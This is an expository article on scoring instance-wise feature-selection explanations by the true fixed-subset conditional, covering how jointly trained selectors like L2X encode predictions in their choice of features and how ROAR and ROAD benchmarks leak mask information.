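# Judging explanations by the true distribution of the outcome given the selected features

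## The distribution of an outcome given part of the input

Explanation methods are programs that identify which parts of an input support a single prediction. These parts can be a patch of pixels in a chest X-ray, a few words in a film review, or two or three lab values in a hospital patient's long record. Users can compare them with what they know about the subject, and researchers can use them as clues about what drives a disease or a loan default.

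Many such methods exist, so people need a way to choose between them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, note that human judgement helps only where people already know which inputs matter. The alternative is to hide everything except the named parts of the input and measure how well one can still predict the outcome. But the result depends on the predictor. Good explanations score too low if the predictor is poor, and bad ones score too high if it has learned to use something other than the visible values. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, therefore argued for scoring explanations on the true distribution of the outcome given the values in the named parts. Nobody knows that distribution outside toy problems, but it has an exact definition, and one can compute it by hand for a small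 enough problem.

### Features, subsets and masks

The input x is a list of features, such as the brightness of each pixel or the result of each lab test. The outcome y is here always one of a finite number of classes. A feature subset S is a set of positions in the list, and x_S is the list of values at those positions. The mask records which features are kept and which are hidden. In software it is usually a row of ones and zeros, and the program replaces each hidden feature with a placeholder, ideally one that never occurs as a real value. Three features have 8 possible subsets. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so the number of possible subsets has 237 digits.

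An explanation method is a rule e that takes the whole input x and returns a subset of its features, e(x) = S. Older feature selection techniques pick one subset for an entire dataset, while these methods pick a subset for each input, which the literature calls "instance-wise" selection. Because the rule takes the whole input, its choice of S can depend on features that it leaves out and that a reader of the explanation never sees.

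Puli and colleagues use a toy problem in which the input is three bits, a, b and c, each set by a separate fair coin toss. If c = 1, the outcome y equals a with probability 0.9 and the opposite of a with probability 0.1. If c = 0, y depends on b in the same way. The bit c is a control-flow feature, meaning that it determines which other features the outcome depends on. Jethani and colleagues give a clinical example with the same structure. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, cardiac imaging is the test to use for predicting the risk of death. If the level is normal, the pain may be unrelated to the heart, and a chest X-ray might be more informative.

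### Averaging over the hidden features

Suppose an observer sees only that a = 1. With probability one half c = 1, and then y = 1 with probability 0.9. Otherwise y follows b, about which the observer knows nothing, and the chance is 0.5. So

F(y=1 | a=1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7.

If a = 0, the chance is 0.3. Knowing only b gives the same two chances as knowing only a. Knowing only the bit c leaves the chance at 0.5.

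The letter F stands for the true joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and F(y | x_S) is the fixed-subset conditional: the distribution of the outcome given the values in S, with S treated as chosen in advance, before anyone looked at x. To get it in general, split the input into the visible part x_S and the hidden part x_H. The rules of probability give

F(y | x_S) = Σ F(x_H | x_S) × F(y | x_S, x_H),

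where the sum runs over all possible values of the hidden features (for continuous features it becomes an integral). The second factor is simply F(y | x), the distribution given the full input. The first factor is a weight, namely how likely those hidden values are in light of the visible ones.

The weights are easy to overlook in the toy problem because they are all equal. If b were always a copy of a and the rule for y stayed the same, a = 1 would imply b = 1, and the probability of y = 1 given only a = 1 would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, whatever the value of c. F(y | x_S) therefore depends on how the features are related, and an estimate of it has to account for that. This is easy when the features are independent, as in the simulations by Puli and colleagues, who redrew the hidden features 500 times and averaged the results.

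The formula is the same whether y is an observed fact, such as the diagnosis in a patient's file, or the output of a trained model. In the second case, x is drawn from the data and y from the model's probabilities for that x. Chen, Song and colleagues use the model's output in *Learning to Explain* (2018), and Jethani and colleagues allow either. If the model outputs the probability of "yes", the average over hidden features is the model's expected output with the visible features held at their values, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) writes as E[f(x) | x_S].

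The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the explanations can differ. Suppose a poorly trained model ignores b and c and outputs 0.7 when a = 1 and 0.3 otherwise. The bit a explains that model completely but leaves much of the data unexplained. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should be about the model or the data.

### The smallest subset that suffices

The goal of instance-wise selection fits in one line. For each input x, find the smallest S such that

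F(y | x_S) = F(y | x).

Someone who sees only the values in S then predicts exactly as well as someone who sees the whole input. Jethani and colleagues credit this formulation to *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019). *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) still starts from it.

When a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the full input gives y = 1 a probability of 0.9. No single bit gives the same probability: a gives 0.7, b gives 0.3 and c gives 0.5. The pair a and c does, because c = 1 means that y copies a, and neither of the other pairs does. If b is 1 instead, the pair a and c still suffices, but so does the pair a and b, because a and b are equal and y can copy either one. The smallest subset is therefore not always unique, and a test that accepted only one of these pairs would be unfair to a method that returned the other.

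Other papers define a sufficient explanation differently. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026), a part of the input suffices only if every instance that contains it receives the same class, so a single counterexample disqualifies it, however improbable. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) sets a weaker condition, using the distribution of the features to give a probabilistic guarantee about the classifier's output over realistic inputs. It also requires that no smaller part of the subset would do as well. Equality of the two conditionals is strict in a different way, because the whole distribution of y must match, not just the most likely class. A subset fails if it keeps the same most likely class but lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.7.

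On real data, using a shorter list of features is likely to reduce predictive accuracy somewhat, as Jethani and colleagues acknowledge. Practical methods therefore require only that the outcome's distribution given the selected features be close to its distribution given the full input. Chen and colleagues fix the number of features beforehand and look for the most informative subset of that size, whereas Ellinson and colleagues penalize each selected feature and let the number vary from input to input. Both approaches need a measure of how close the two distributions are.

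### The log score

Let q be any predictor that takes x_S as input and assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Its log score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, E[log q(y | x_S)], measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Higher scores are better, and q reaches the maximum of zero only if it always gives probability 1 to the outcome that occurs. An outcome that occurs scores −0.105 if q gave it probability 0.9 and −2.303 if q gave it probability 0.1.

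For a fixed S, compare q with the true conditional:

E[log F(y | x_S)] − E[log q(y | x_S)] = E[ Σ F(y | x_S) × log( F(y | x_S) / q(y | x_S) ) ]

= E[ KL( F(y | x_S) ‖ q(y | x_S) ) ] ≥ 0.

The sum in the first line runs over the outcomes y. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The KL divergence between p and q is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. So no predictor that uses only x_S can do better than the true conditional distribution, and any other predictor does worse by exactly its average KL divergence from that distribution. Chen and colleagues base the training of their explainer on the same inequality.

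Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. One example is the average probability given to the outcome that occurs, without the logarithm. A forecaster who knows that the chance of an event is 0.7 would average 0.7 under this score by claiming the event is certain, but only 0.58 by stating 0.7.

In the three-bit problem, a predictor that sees nothing does best by answering 0.5, which scores log 0.5 = −0.693. The best possible score from a alone is 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = −0.611, and from the full input it is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325. An overconfident predictor that sees only a and gives probability 0.9 to y being equal to a scores −0.765, which is worse than seeing nothing. The difference of 0.154 nats between −0.765 and −0.611 is the KL divergence, and it is due entirely to the predictor's error. Judging the explanation by the score of −0.765 would therefore lead to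 the wrong conclusion that a is useless.

### Two conditionals

So far S has stayed put. An explanation method varies it from input to input, and then there are two distributions to keep apart.

A switching explanation for the same problem shows a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. It always displays the one bit that y copies, and it never displays c. If the display reads a = 1, the fixed-subset conditional F(y=1 | a=1) is 0.7, as before. But a reader who knows how the method works can infer from the choice of a that c = 1, so the probability that y = 1 is 0.9. This second number comes from the explanation conditional, F(y | x_S, e(x) = S), which is the distribution of the outcome given the values in S and the fact that the explanation method chose S. Puli and colleagues note that knowing the explanation means knowing both the values and the selection, and that either can carry information about y.

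Both conditionals can score the switching explanation. In nine cases out of ten y equals the bit on display. The explanation conditional gives that outcome probability 0.9, for a score of −0.325, the same as for the full input. The fixed-subset conditional gives it only 0.7, for a score of

0.9 log 0.7 + 0.1 log 0.3 = −0.441.

The gap is 0.116 nats, which is the KL divergence between a 90:10 and a 70:30 distribution. The two calculations use the same visible values and outcomes, and differ only in knowledge of c, which the choice of bit reveals. Puli and colleagues call it encoding when the choice of features carries information about the outcome beyond the values of those features. Encoding also occurs in real explanation methods.

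Here are the log scores of several explanations of the three-bit problem under each conditional.

| What the explanation shows | Fixed-subset conditional | Explanation conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Always c | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Always a | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | −0.441 | −0.325 |
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Everything | −0.325 | −0.325 |

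The columns agree wherever the choice of features gives the reader no new information. This happens when an explanation always shows a, because there is no choice to make, and when it shows c along with the relevant bit, because the reader can work out the choice from the value of c.

The explanation conditional is the correct distribution for anyone who knows how the method selects features, whereas the fixed-subset conditional is badly calibrated in this example, giving a probability of 0.7 to something that happens 90 percent of the time. But an explanation that displays a = 1 implies that this value supports the prediction, and without c the value gives the prediction a probability of only 0.7. Under the explanation conditional, the switching explanation scores the same as the one that shows c while using half as many features, so any preference for short explanations would favour the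 one that conceals c.

An explanation scored with the fixed-subset conditional falls short of the full-input score by the average KL divergence between F(y | x) and F(y | x_S), as Puli and colleagues and Ellinson and colleagues both derive. A method can therefore reach the full-input score of −0.325 only if the two distributions are the same for almost every input, which is the goal of instance-wise selection. The switching explanation does not meet this condition and scores 0.116 below the full-input score.

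The switching method still scores −0.441, well above the −0.611 for always showing a. This doesn't contradict the optimality result, which applies to a single fixed S scored over all inputs. The switching method uses c to choose which bit to show, so it shows a only when y copies a. This selection raises its score even though F(y | x_S) does not use c to predict y.

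## A single-pixel explanation that classifies digits

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Jethani and colleagues used it to test L2X, the explanation method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Explain*. They tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels per explanation, looking for the smallest that kept accuracy within 5% of a model trained on whole images, and chose one pixel. Given a single pixel from each image, L2X's predictor classified 96.0% of the 10,000 test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for the whole-image model.

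One pixel's brightness cannot carry that much information about a digit. If L2X had always selected the same pixel, and that pixel were either black or white, a predictor could have guessed only two different digits and been right on at most about a fifth of the images. Most of the accuracy must therefore have come from the choice of pixel, which varied from image to image. When Jethani and colleagues scored the pixels L2X selected with an evaluator trained on random masks, accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to chance.

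### Training a selector and a predictor together

L2X consists of two neural networks. The selector takes the whole input and picks features, and the predictor takes the masked input and estimates the outcome. INVASE has the same two parts. Training repeats four steps:

1. The selector computes a score for each feature and draws a mask at random according to the scores.
2. The program hides every feature that the mask leaves out.
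3. The predictor turns the masked input into a probability for each class.
4. The program adjusts both networks to raise the log-probability of the correct class, minus any charge for the number of features shown.

Jethani and colleagues write the goal of both methods as a single quantity to maximize:

E[ log q(y | masked x) ] − λ × E[ number of features shown ],

where q is the predictor and λ is the price of showing one more feature.

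L2X sets a fixed limit on the number of selected features instead of penalizing each one. It hides features by multiplying them by zero. During training, it replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax trick, to calculate how a small change in the selector would affect the prediction. INVASE keeps the penalty and gives each feature its own probability of selection, so the number of features can vary. Yoon and colleagues train its selector with an actor-critic technique from reinforcement learning, which rewards masks according to how well the predictor performs with them compared with a third network that receives the whole input. This baseline makes training more stable without changing which selector and predictor are best.

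The objective rewards accuracy regardless of how the information reaches the predictor. In INVASE, the method by Yoon and colleagues, the predictor receives the mask as a separate input, according to a published summary. In L2X, the predictor can largely reconstruct the mask from the zeros. The best predictor for a given selector therefore uses both the mask and the values, so it is the explanation conditional, F(y | x_S, e(x) = S).

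Chen and colleagues had set out to maximize the mutual information between the selected values and the outcome, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They derived their training objective as a lower bound on this quantity. But the derivation uses outcomes drawn from F(y | x_S), whereas in training each outcome belongs to a complete input that also determined S, so the bound can fail. It fails for the switching explanation of the three-bit problem, which shows only the bit that y copies. There, a jointly trained predictor scores higher than the fixed-subset conditional, which should be the upper limit.

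*Explaining by Removing* (2020) accepts the information-theoretic interpretation of L2X only if the predictor equals the distribution of the outcome given the selected values. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) instead treats the selector and predictor as one statistical model and shows that L2X maximizes a lower bound on its likelihood. This describes the training better, because L2X fits a classifier in which only a few selected features reach the predictor.

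### Counting the masks

Jethani and colleagues prove that the choice of features can itself convey the class. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the input determines the class with certainty, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that each additional selected feature lowers the objective. Under these conditions, the best joint solution selects at most one feature.

Suppose each of the ten digits has its own pixel. The selector classifies the image and shows only the pixel assigned to that digit. The predictor then identifies the digit from the pixel's position, ignoring its brightness. The correct digit always gets probability 1, so the log score is zero, its maximum. Showing more pixels cannot raise the score and increases the penalty on the number of pixels selected.

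The lemma allows for selecting no features because an empty mask can also stand for a class. With D features, D + 1 masks show at most one of them. BASE-X, a joint method that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison, did something close to this on MNIST, showing few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7.

If the limit is two pixels, the number of possible masks rises to 1 + 784 + 306,936 = 307,721. A further lemma in the paper shows that a code of that size can also convey uncertainty, because each mask can stand for a full set of class probabilities. The three-bit problem needs only two masks, since the full input always gives y = 1 a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. The selector can show nothing when the probability is 0.9 and the bit c when it is 0.1. The predictor then scores as well as it would with the whole input, although the selector shows only half a feature on average and the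 predictor never uses the value of c.

| What the explanation shows | Joint objective | Fixed-subset log score |
|---|---|---|
| The bit that y copies, and c | −0.325 − 2λ | −0.325 |
| The bit that y copies | −0.325 − λ | −0.441 |
| Nothing if y = 1 is likely, c if it is unlikely | −0.325 − 0.5λ | −0.693 |

For any positive price, the joint objective ranks these three explanations in the opposite order to the fixed-subset conditional.

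Lemma 1 describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. On MNIST, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization with so many features. L2X also doesn't need a code when it can show more of the image. In their MNIST test, Chen and colleagues used only the digits 3 and 8 and let L2X show 4 of 49 square patches. They gave the masked images to the original classifier, which had not trained alongside the selector and so could not have learned a code from it. Its answers matched those for the full images 95.8% of the time. This is better evidence for the patches, but the classifier had not trained on mostly blank images, so it is hard to know what its answers on them mean.

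### Leaving out the feature that decides which others matter

A joint method can also go wrong without any arbitrary code. Lemma 2 concerns outcomes that follow a decision tree, in which control-flow features determine the branch and each branch ends in a rule that uses a unique set of features. The selector can show only the features in the rule that applies, and the predictor can identify the rule from that set and apply it correctly. Showing the control-flow features would mean selecting more features without improving the prediction, so the best joint solution omits them.

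The switching explanation does this when it leaves out c. This works because the two rules use different bits. If y copied a when c = 1 and reversed it when c = 0, both rules would use only a, and showing a would not reveal which one applied.

In the chest-pain example, a joint method would show each patient's doctor the test that mattered, but never the troponin level that determined which test mattered. This matters in practice because researchers have used joint methods to identify the features involved in predicting individual patients' deaths.

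Jethani and colleagues checked the lemma on three synthetic datasets with eleven features. The sign of the eleventh feature determines which group of the other features generates the outcome, so the eleventh matters for every input. But L2X selected it for only 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of inputs in the three datasets, and INVASE selected it for 41.1%, 47.2% and 37.6%.

These rates are far too low for a feature that always matters, but they are above the zero that the lemma predicts. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to spare places in L2X's selection. The L2X figures fit that explanation. In the third dataset, both rules use four features and L2X could select five, so it could include the eleventh feature without dropping any of the four. In the other two datasets, it could select only four, and one of the rules needed all of them.

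Ellinson and colleagues still train their selector and predictor together, but they fill the hidden features with random draws from the data so that no fixed placeholder reveals the mask.

### Why the choice should earn no credit

Someone who presents a bright pixel as the explanation for a 7 claims that brightness at that position is a reason to expect a 7. We can test this by fixing the position in advance and checking how often an image with that brightness there is a 7. F(y | x_S) gives this frequency. The explanation conditional instead measures how well one could work out the digit from the selector's behaviour.

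Swapping the pixels that the code in Lemma 1 assigns to 4 and 9, then retraining the predictor, leaves the joint score unchanged. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten pixels to ten digits, and every one gets a perfect score. The score therefore cannot measure whether the selected pixel is evidence about the digit. In a talk on his work with Jethani and colleagues, Ranganath attributed the flaw to the objective, under which the best explainer makes the prediction itself instead of highlighting the inputs that are useful for it.

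Researchers in natural language processing found the same problem in models that select a few words from a text and classify the text from those words alone. They commonly called the selected words, or highlight, "faithful" if they were provably the predictor's only input. L2X's single pixel would pass that test. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the test is too weak, because the selector can classify the text itself and encode its answer in which words it highlights. They call this a Trojan explanation.

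To test whether masks contain such information in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. For the model Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016, which trains its selector and predictor together, the classifier was right for 69.1% of film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% of news articles (chance is 25%). On a medical dataset, it did no better than chance. For FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor one after the other, the classifier was right for 35.4% of the news articles, so separate training does not by itself keep information out of the mask.

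Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results do not prove the predictors used the pattern. Some of the correlation could be harmless. If people who liked a film tended to give their verdict in the last line, even a good highlight would fall in different places in positive and negative reviews.

### What a reader can learn from the choice

One objection is that the score ignores information the reader has, because the reader sees the mask as well as the values. A cardiologist who sees that a method chose cardiac imaging may correctly infer that the patient's troponin was abnormal.

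One reason is that most readers do not know how to interpret the choice of pixel. The L2X predictor learned its code from 60,000 labelled images, but the person looking at the pixel does not have that code. Jacovi and Goldberg list claims that people might attach to a highlight, such as that the marked text supports the decision or is sufficient for it. They think people are unlikely to take the pattern of marks alone as sufficient.

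Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible patches were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57, and INVASE averaged 2.85. L2X's predictor still classified 75.0% of the test X-rays correctly, close to the 78.0% of a model that saw the whole image, even though the radiologists could not see enough in L2X's patches to make the diagnosis.

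Joint training can still produce readable explanations. Chen and colleagues showed people ten words that L2X had selected from each of 500 film reviews. Excluding the reviews that people judged neutral, their judgements of sentiment matched the model's label 84.4% of the time. They didn't know of any code linking the selection to the label, so the words themselves must have conveyed the sentiment.

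A reader who does know the code can tell from L2X's pixel which digit the selector chose, but printing the prediction would convey the same thing and would not be an explanation. The cardiologist learns more, because the choice of imaging reveals something about the patient. But other hidden facts, such as an earlier heart attack, might also have led to that choice, and the cardiologist can't tell from the display which one did. Showing the troponin value removes the ambiguity but adds one more feature to the explanation. Under the fixed-subset conditional, the troponin information counts once the value is shown, which seems right if the purpose is to let people check the grounds for a prediction.

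Scoring an explanation with the fixed-subset conditional does not establish how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who is disappointed that a film about the history of Iran is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the data, and then shows only "disappointed". If it shows that word only after classifying a review as negative, a jointly trained predictor will treat the word as almost conclusive. The fixed-subset conditional avoids this because it includes every review that contains the word, even those that say "not disappointed". But the word is still some evidence of a negative review, and its score does not show that "Iran" drove the decision.

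The ten-word test has the same limitation. People matched the label slightly more often when they read only L2X's words than when they read whole reviews, for which Chen and colleagues report 83.3%. We would expect this if the selector had classified each review first and then picked words to match.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy, the predictor first classifies the full text, and the selector must then find a highlight for which the same predictor gives the same answer. The selection can no longer influence the decision, and a reader can take the highlight as evidence for that decision. They also train the predictor on random highlights so that it works on partial texts. Because these highlights are random, a selector can't use them as a code. Their check is less demanding than matching F(y | x), because only the predicted class has to stay the same.

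## Retraining a predictor on the explainer's own masks

The easiest way to score an explanation is to mask the input and give it to an existing model. That model has usually been trained only on whole inputs, so its predictions on mostly blank ones can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that gets 76.68% of the test photographs right. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New ResNet-50 models trained on photographs damaged in the same way averaged 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original model could not use it.

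Because of this mismatch between training and test inputs, known as distribution shift, a fall in accuracy after the "important" pixels are removed could come from the loss of evidence or from the holes left in the image. Hooker and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with 16 features, only four of which are informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until all twelve were gone.

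### Remove and retrain

Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), builds the retraining into the test:

1. Apply the explanation method to every training and test image, and rank the pixels of each image by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked fraction with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

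A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels and ran a reverse version, "keep and retrain", which keeps only the top-ranked pixels. They trained five ResNet-50 models on each of the resulting 540 datasets. For comparison, they included a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the model being explained.

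Several popular methods did worse than the random ranking. The table shows the retrained model's ImageNet accuracy with only the 10% of pixels that each method ranked lowest, and with only the 10% ranked highest. The plain gradient ranks a pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's output. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop alters how gradients pass through the network. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

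| Ranking | Lowest-ranked 10% visible (ROAR, lower is better) | Highest-ranked 10% visible (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |

The two columns rank the five methods in exactly opposite orders. Hooker and colleagues preferred ROAR because its scores are more spread out, but spread doesn't show which order is right. Oddly, Guided Backprop's least important pixels support nearly the same accuracy as its most important ones, and both beat a random tenth of the image. One possible reason is that the retrained model also learns from the shape of the holes.

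### What the retrained model converges to

A masked image contains the values of the remaining pixels and, if the filling is recognizable, the mask as well. With enough data and training, a model retrained on the selected features to maximize the log score therefore approaches

F(y | x_S, e(x) = S),

the explanation conditional, when the proposed standard is F(y | x_S). ROAR shows the model the leftover features instead. If R stands for those, the model approaches F(y | x_R, e(x) = S). The condition e(x) = S appears in both cases because the explanation method made every mask in the training data.

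Retraining removes the distribution shift by matching the training masks to the test masks, but this also gives the model labelled examples from which it can learn what each mask implies about the class. Jethani and colleagues make this objection to ROAR. The single-pixel L2X explanations show how serious the problem could be in the keep-and-retrain version, because a retrained evaluator would receive the same masked images as L2X's own predictor and could learn the same code linking masks to classes. Training on masks drawn independently of the input avoids this.

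*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raised this concern soon after ROAR was introduced. It used the benchmark but noted that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained model additional cues.

### Class information in the masks alone

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how well those cues predict the class. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and eight explanation methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and three noise-averaged variants of each. They trained a classifier on the masks alone, without any pixel values. For one variant of Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

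A retrained model can use this information only if it can tell which pixels were filled in. Rong and colleagues tested whether this is possible by training a small network to label each pixel as original or filled in. The network made almost no mistakes when the filling was a constant colour.

They separate the contributions with mutual information. Let M be the mask and Z the image after filling. Then

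I(Z; y) = I(Z; y | M) + I(M; y) − I(M; y | Z).

The left side is everything the retrained model could learn about the class from the filled image. The first term on the right is what the image adds once the mask is known, which Rong and colleagues call the feature information and want to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask alone. The third term is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known, and it offsets the second. If the holes are clearly visible, the image already reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's class information.

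In ROAR, this leakage lowers the explanation method's score. Rong and colleagues give the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A sensible method marks the object, and ROAR removes it. The retrained model then predicts the class from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the method gets a bad score for a good explanation. Under keep-and-retrain, the same leakage would raise the score.

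This makes some of the figures that Hooker and colleagues report look suspicious. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image. After ROAR removed the 90% of Birdsnap pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, the retrained models still got 65.02% right, compared with 66.65% on whole photographs and 38.12% after random removal. ROAR's accuracy figure can't show whether the remaining 10% of pixels held nearly all the evidence or the pattern of removal supplied much of it.

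The decomposition misses some leakage. In the three-bit problem, the switching explanation shows only the bit that y copies, so its mask reveals c and nothing else. Since c alone carries no information about y, the mask term I(M; y) is zero, and the formula counts the whole gain over guessing, 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, as feature information. But the fixed-subset conditional gains only 0.252 nats from the same visible bit. The other 0.116 nats come from combining the bit with the mask, and the feature term includes them because it conditions on the mask. Even a perfect estimate of the feature information would therefore differ from a score based on F(y | x_S).

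### Making the holes harder to see

Rong and colleagues propose a better filling, which sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four neighbours that share an edge with the pixel get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their averages depend on one another, so the program solves for all of them at once. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognize exact averages. The pixel-labelling network was much worse at spotting these fillings, though it did not fail completely.

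The new filling made the ranking of the eight methods depend less on which pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues ranked the methods once with the most important pixels removed first, as in ROAR, and once with the least important removed first. With constant filling and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01, meaning no agreement (1 would mean identical orders). With the new filling it was 0.61. Under constant filling, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, whose masks had carried the most class information, was the worst of the four Integrated Gradients methods in the ROAR ranking and the best in the reverse one. With the new filling, it came first in both.

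Retraining also made much less difference. The correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and named the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Scoring one explanation method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. Skipping retraining also blocks leakage more directly than any filling could, because the model being tested never trains on the explanation method's masks, so it can't learn a code from them.

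Agreement between two removal orders is only indirect evidence of accuracy, since both could be wrong in the same way. ROAD also gives the model one smoothed guess at the hidden pixels, whereas F(y | x_S) averages over all the values those pixels might have had. ROAD's method of filling in pixels relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it has no obvious equivalent for a list of lab results.

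*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; current version from a 2026 workshop) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. Blur could matter because it groups the removed pixels into connected regions, and a model can guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours more easily than it can guess a missing object. That would also help explain VarGrad's scores, since Hooker and colleagues observed that it tended to remove whole objects.

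*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) identifies another kind of leak. Many methods give a feature a negative score when it is evidence for a rival class, even if it is also evidence for the correct class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these features stay in the image longest. Once the main evidence is gone, they are the best remaining clue to the correct class, and the retrained model does unexpectedly well. The leaked information is in the values of the remaining pixels, so hiding the mask would not stop the leak. This may also partly explain SmoothGrad's poor results under ROAR, since Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores, which discards the sign, improved every method they tried it on.

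Researchers still use ROAD for mask leakage itself. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces an explanation method and reports ROAD scores for three ImageNet classifiers as its "leakage-aware" test.

### When the leftovers are useless

ROAR has another weakness, which no way of filling in the removed features can fix. It gives its best score when the remaining features predict the outcome no better than guessing. Puli and colleagues prove that the switching explanation gets this score on the three-bit problem (Proposition 1).

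Take an input with c = 1. The explanation selects a, and ROAR removes it, leaving b and c. The retrained model can see that y copies a, but a has gone and b is an unrelated coin toss:

F(y=1 | b, c=1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5.

The same happens with a and b exchanged when c = 0. So the retrained model can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, which gives a log score of −0.693. No explanation can make a well-trained model score lower than that, since the model can always predict 0.5 whatever its input.

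| What the explanation selects | Retrained score on the leftovers (lower is better) | Fixed-subset score of the selection (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always c | −0.509 | −0.693 |
| Always a | −0.509 | −0.611 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | −0.693 | −0.441 |
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | −0.693 | −0.325 |
| Everything | −0.693 | −0.325 |

ROAR cannot distinguish the explanation that conceals c from the one that shows it, because c is useful only together with the bit it points to. Once that bit is removed, c no longer helps predict the outcome, so the test does not detect that the explanation should have included c. The mask does not cause the failure this time, since it reveals only c, which is still visible among the remaining features. An evaluator using the exact fixed-subset conditional for b and c would also give the switching explanation −0.693.

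Puli and colleagues found the same tie with images. They divided each picture into four patches. A colour on the left determined which of two animal photographs on the right set the label. ROAR gave 0.69, the highest possible score on their scale, both to an explanation that showed the colour and the relevant animal and to one that showed only the animal.

### What FRESH scores

Puli and colleagues extend Proposition 1 to the text method FRESH, which they describe as predicting the label from the inputs that the explanation leaves out. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), which introduced FRESH, instead describes predicting the label from the inputs that the explanation keeps. FRESH trains one model on full texts, uses it to score the words, extracts the highest-scoring words or passage, and then trains and tests a separate classifier only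 on the extracts. An extract is good if that classifier predicts well from it.

The proof about leftovers therefore doesn't apply to FRESH as published, but its conclusion still holds on the three-bit problem. FRESH deletes whatever the explanation omits, so for the switching explanation its classifier receives a single bit, with no indication of whether it is a or b. That bit is always the one that y copies, so the classifier can reach the full-input score of −0.325 without ever receiving c.

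Deleting the unselected features removes some codes. L2X's digit code would be lost, because a single pixel without its position is just a brightness value. But a code can survive in text, because a word is still recognizable without its position. A selector could extract "the" from every negative review and "a" from every positive one, and a classifier trained on those extracts would soon learn which word goes with which label.

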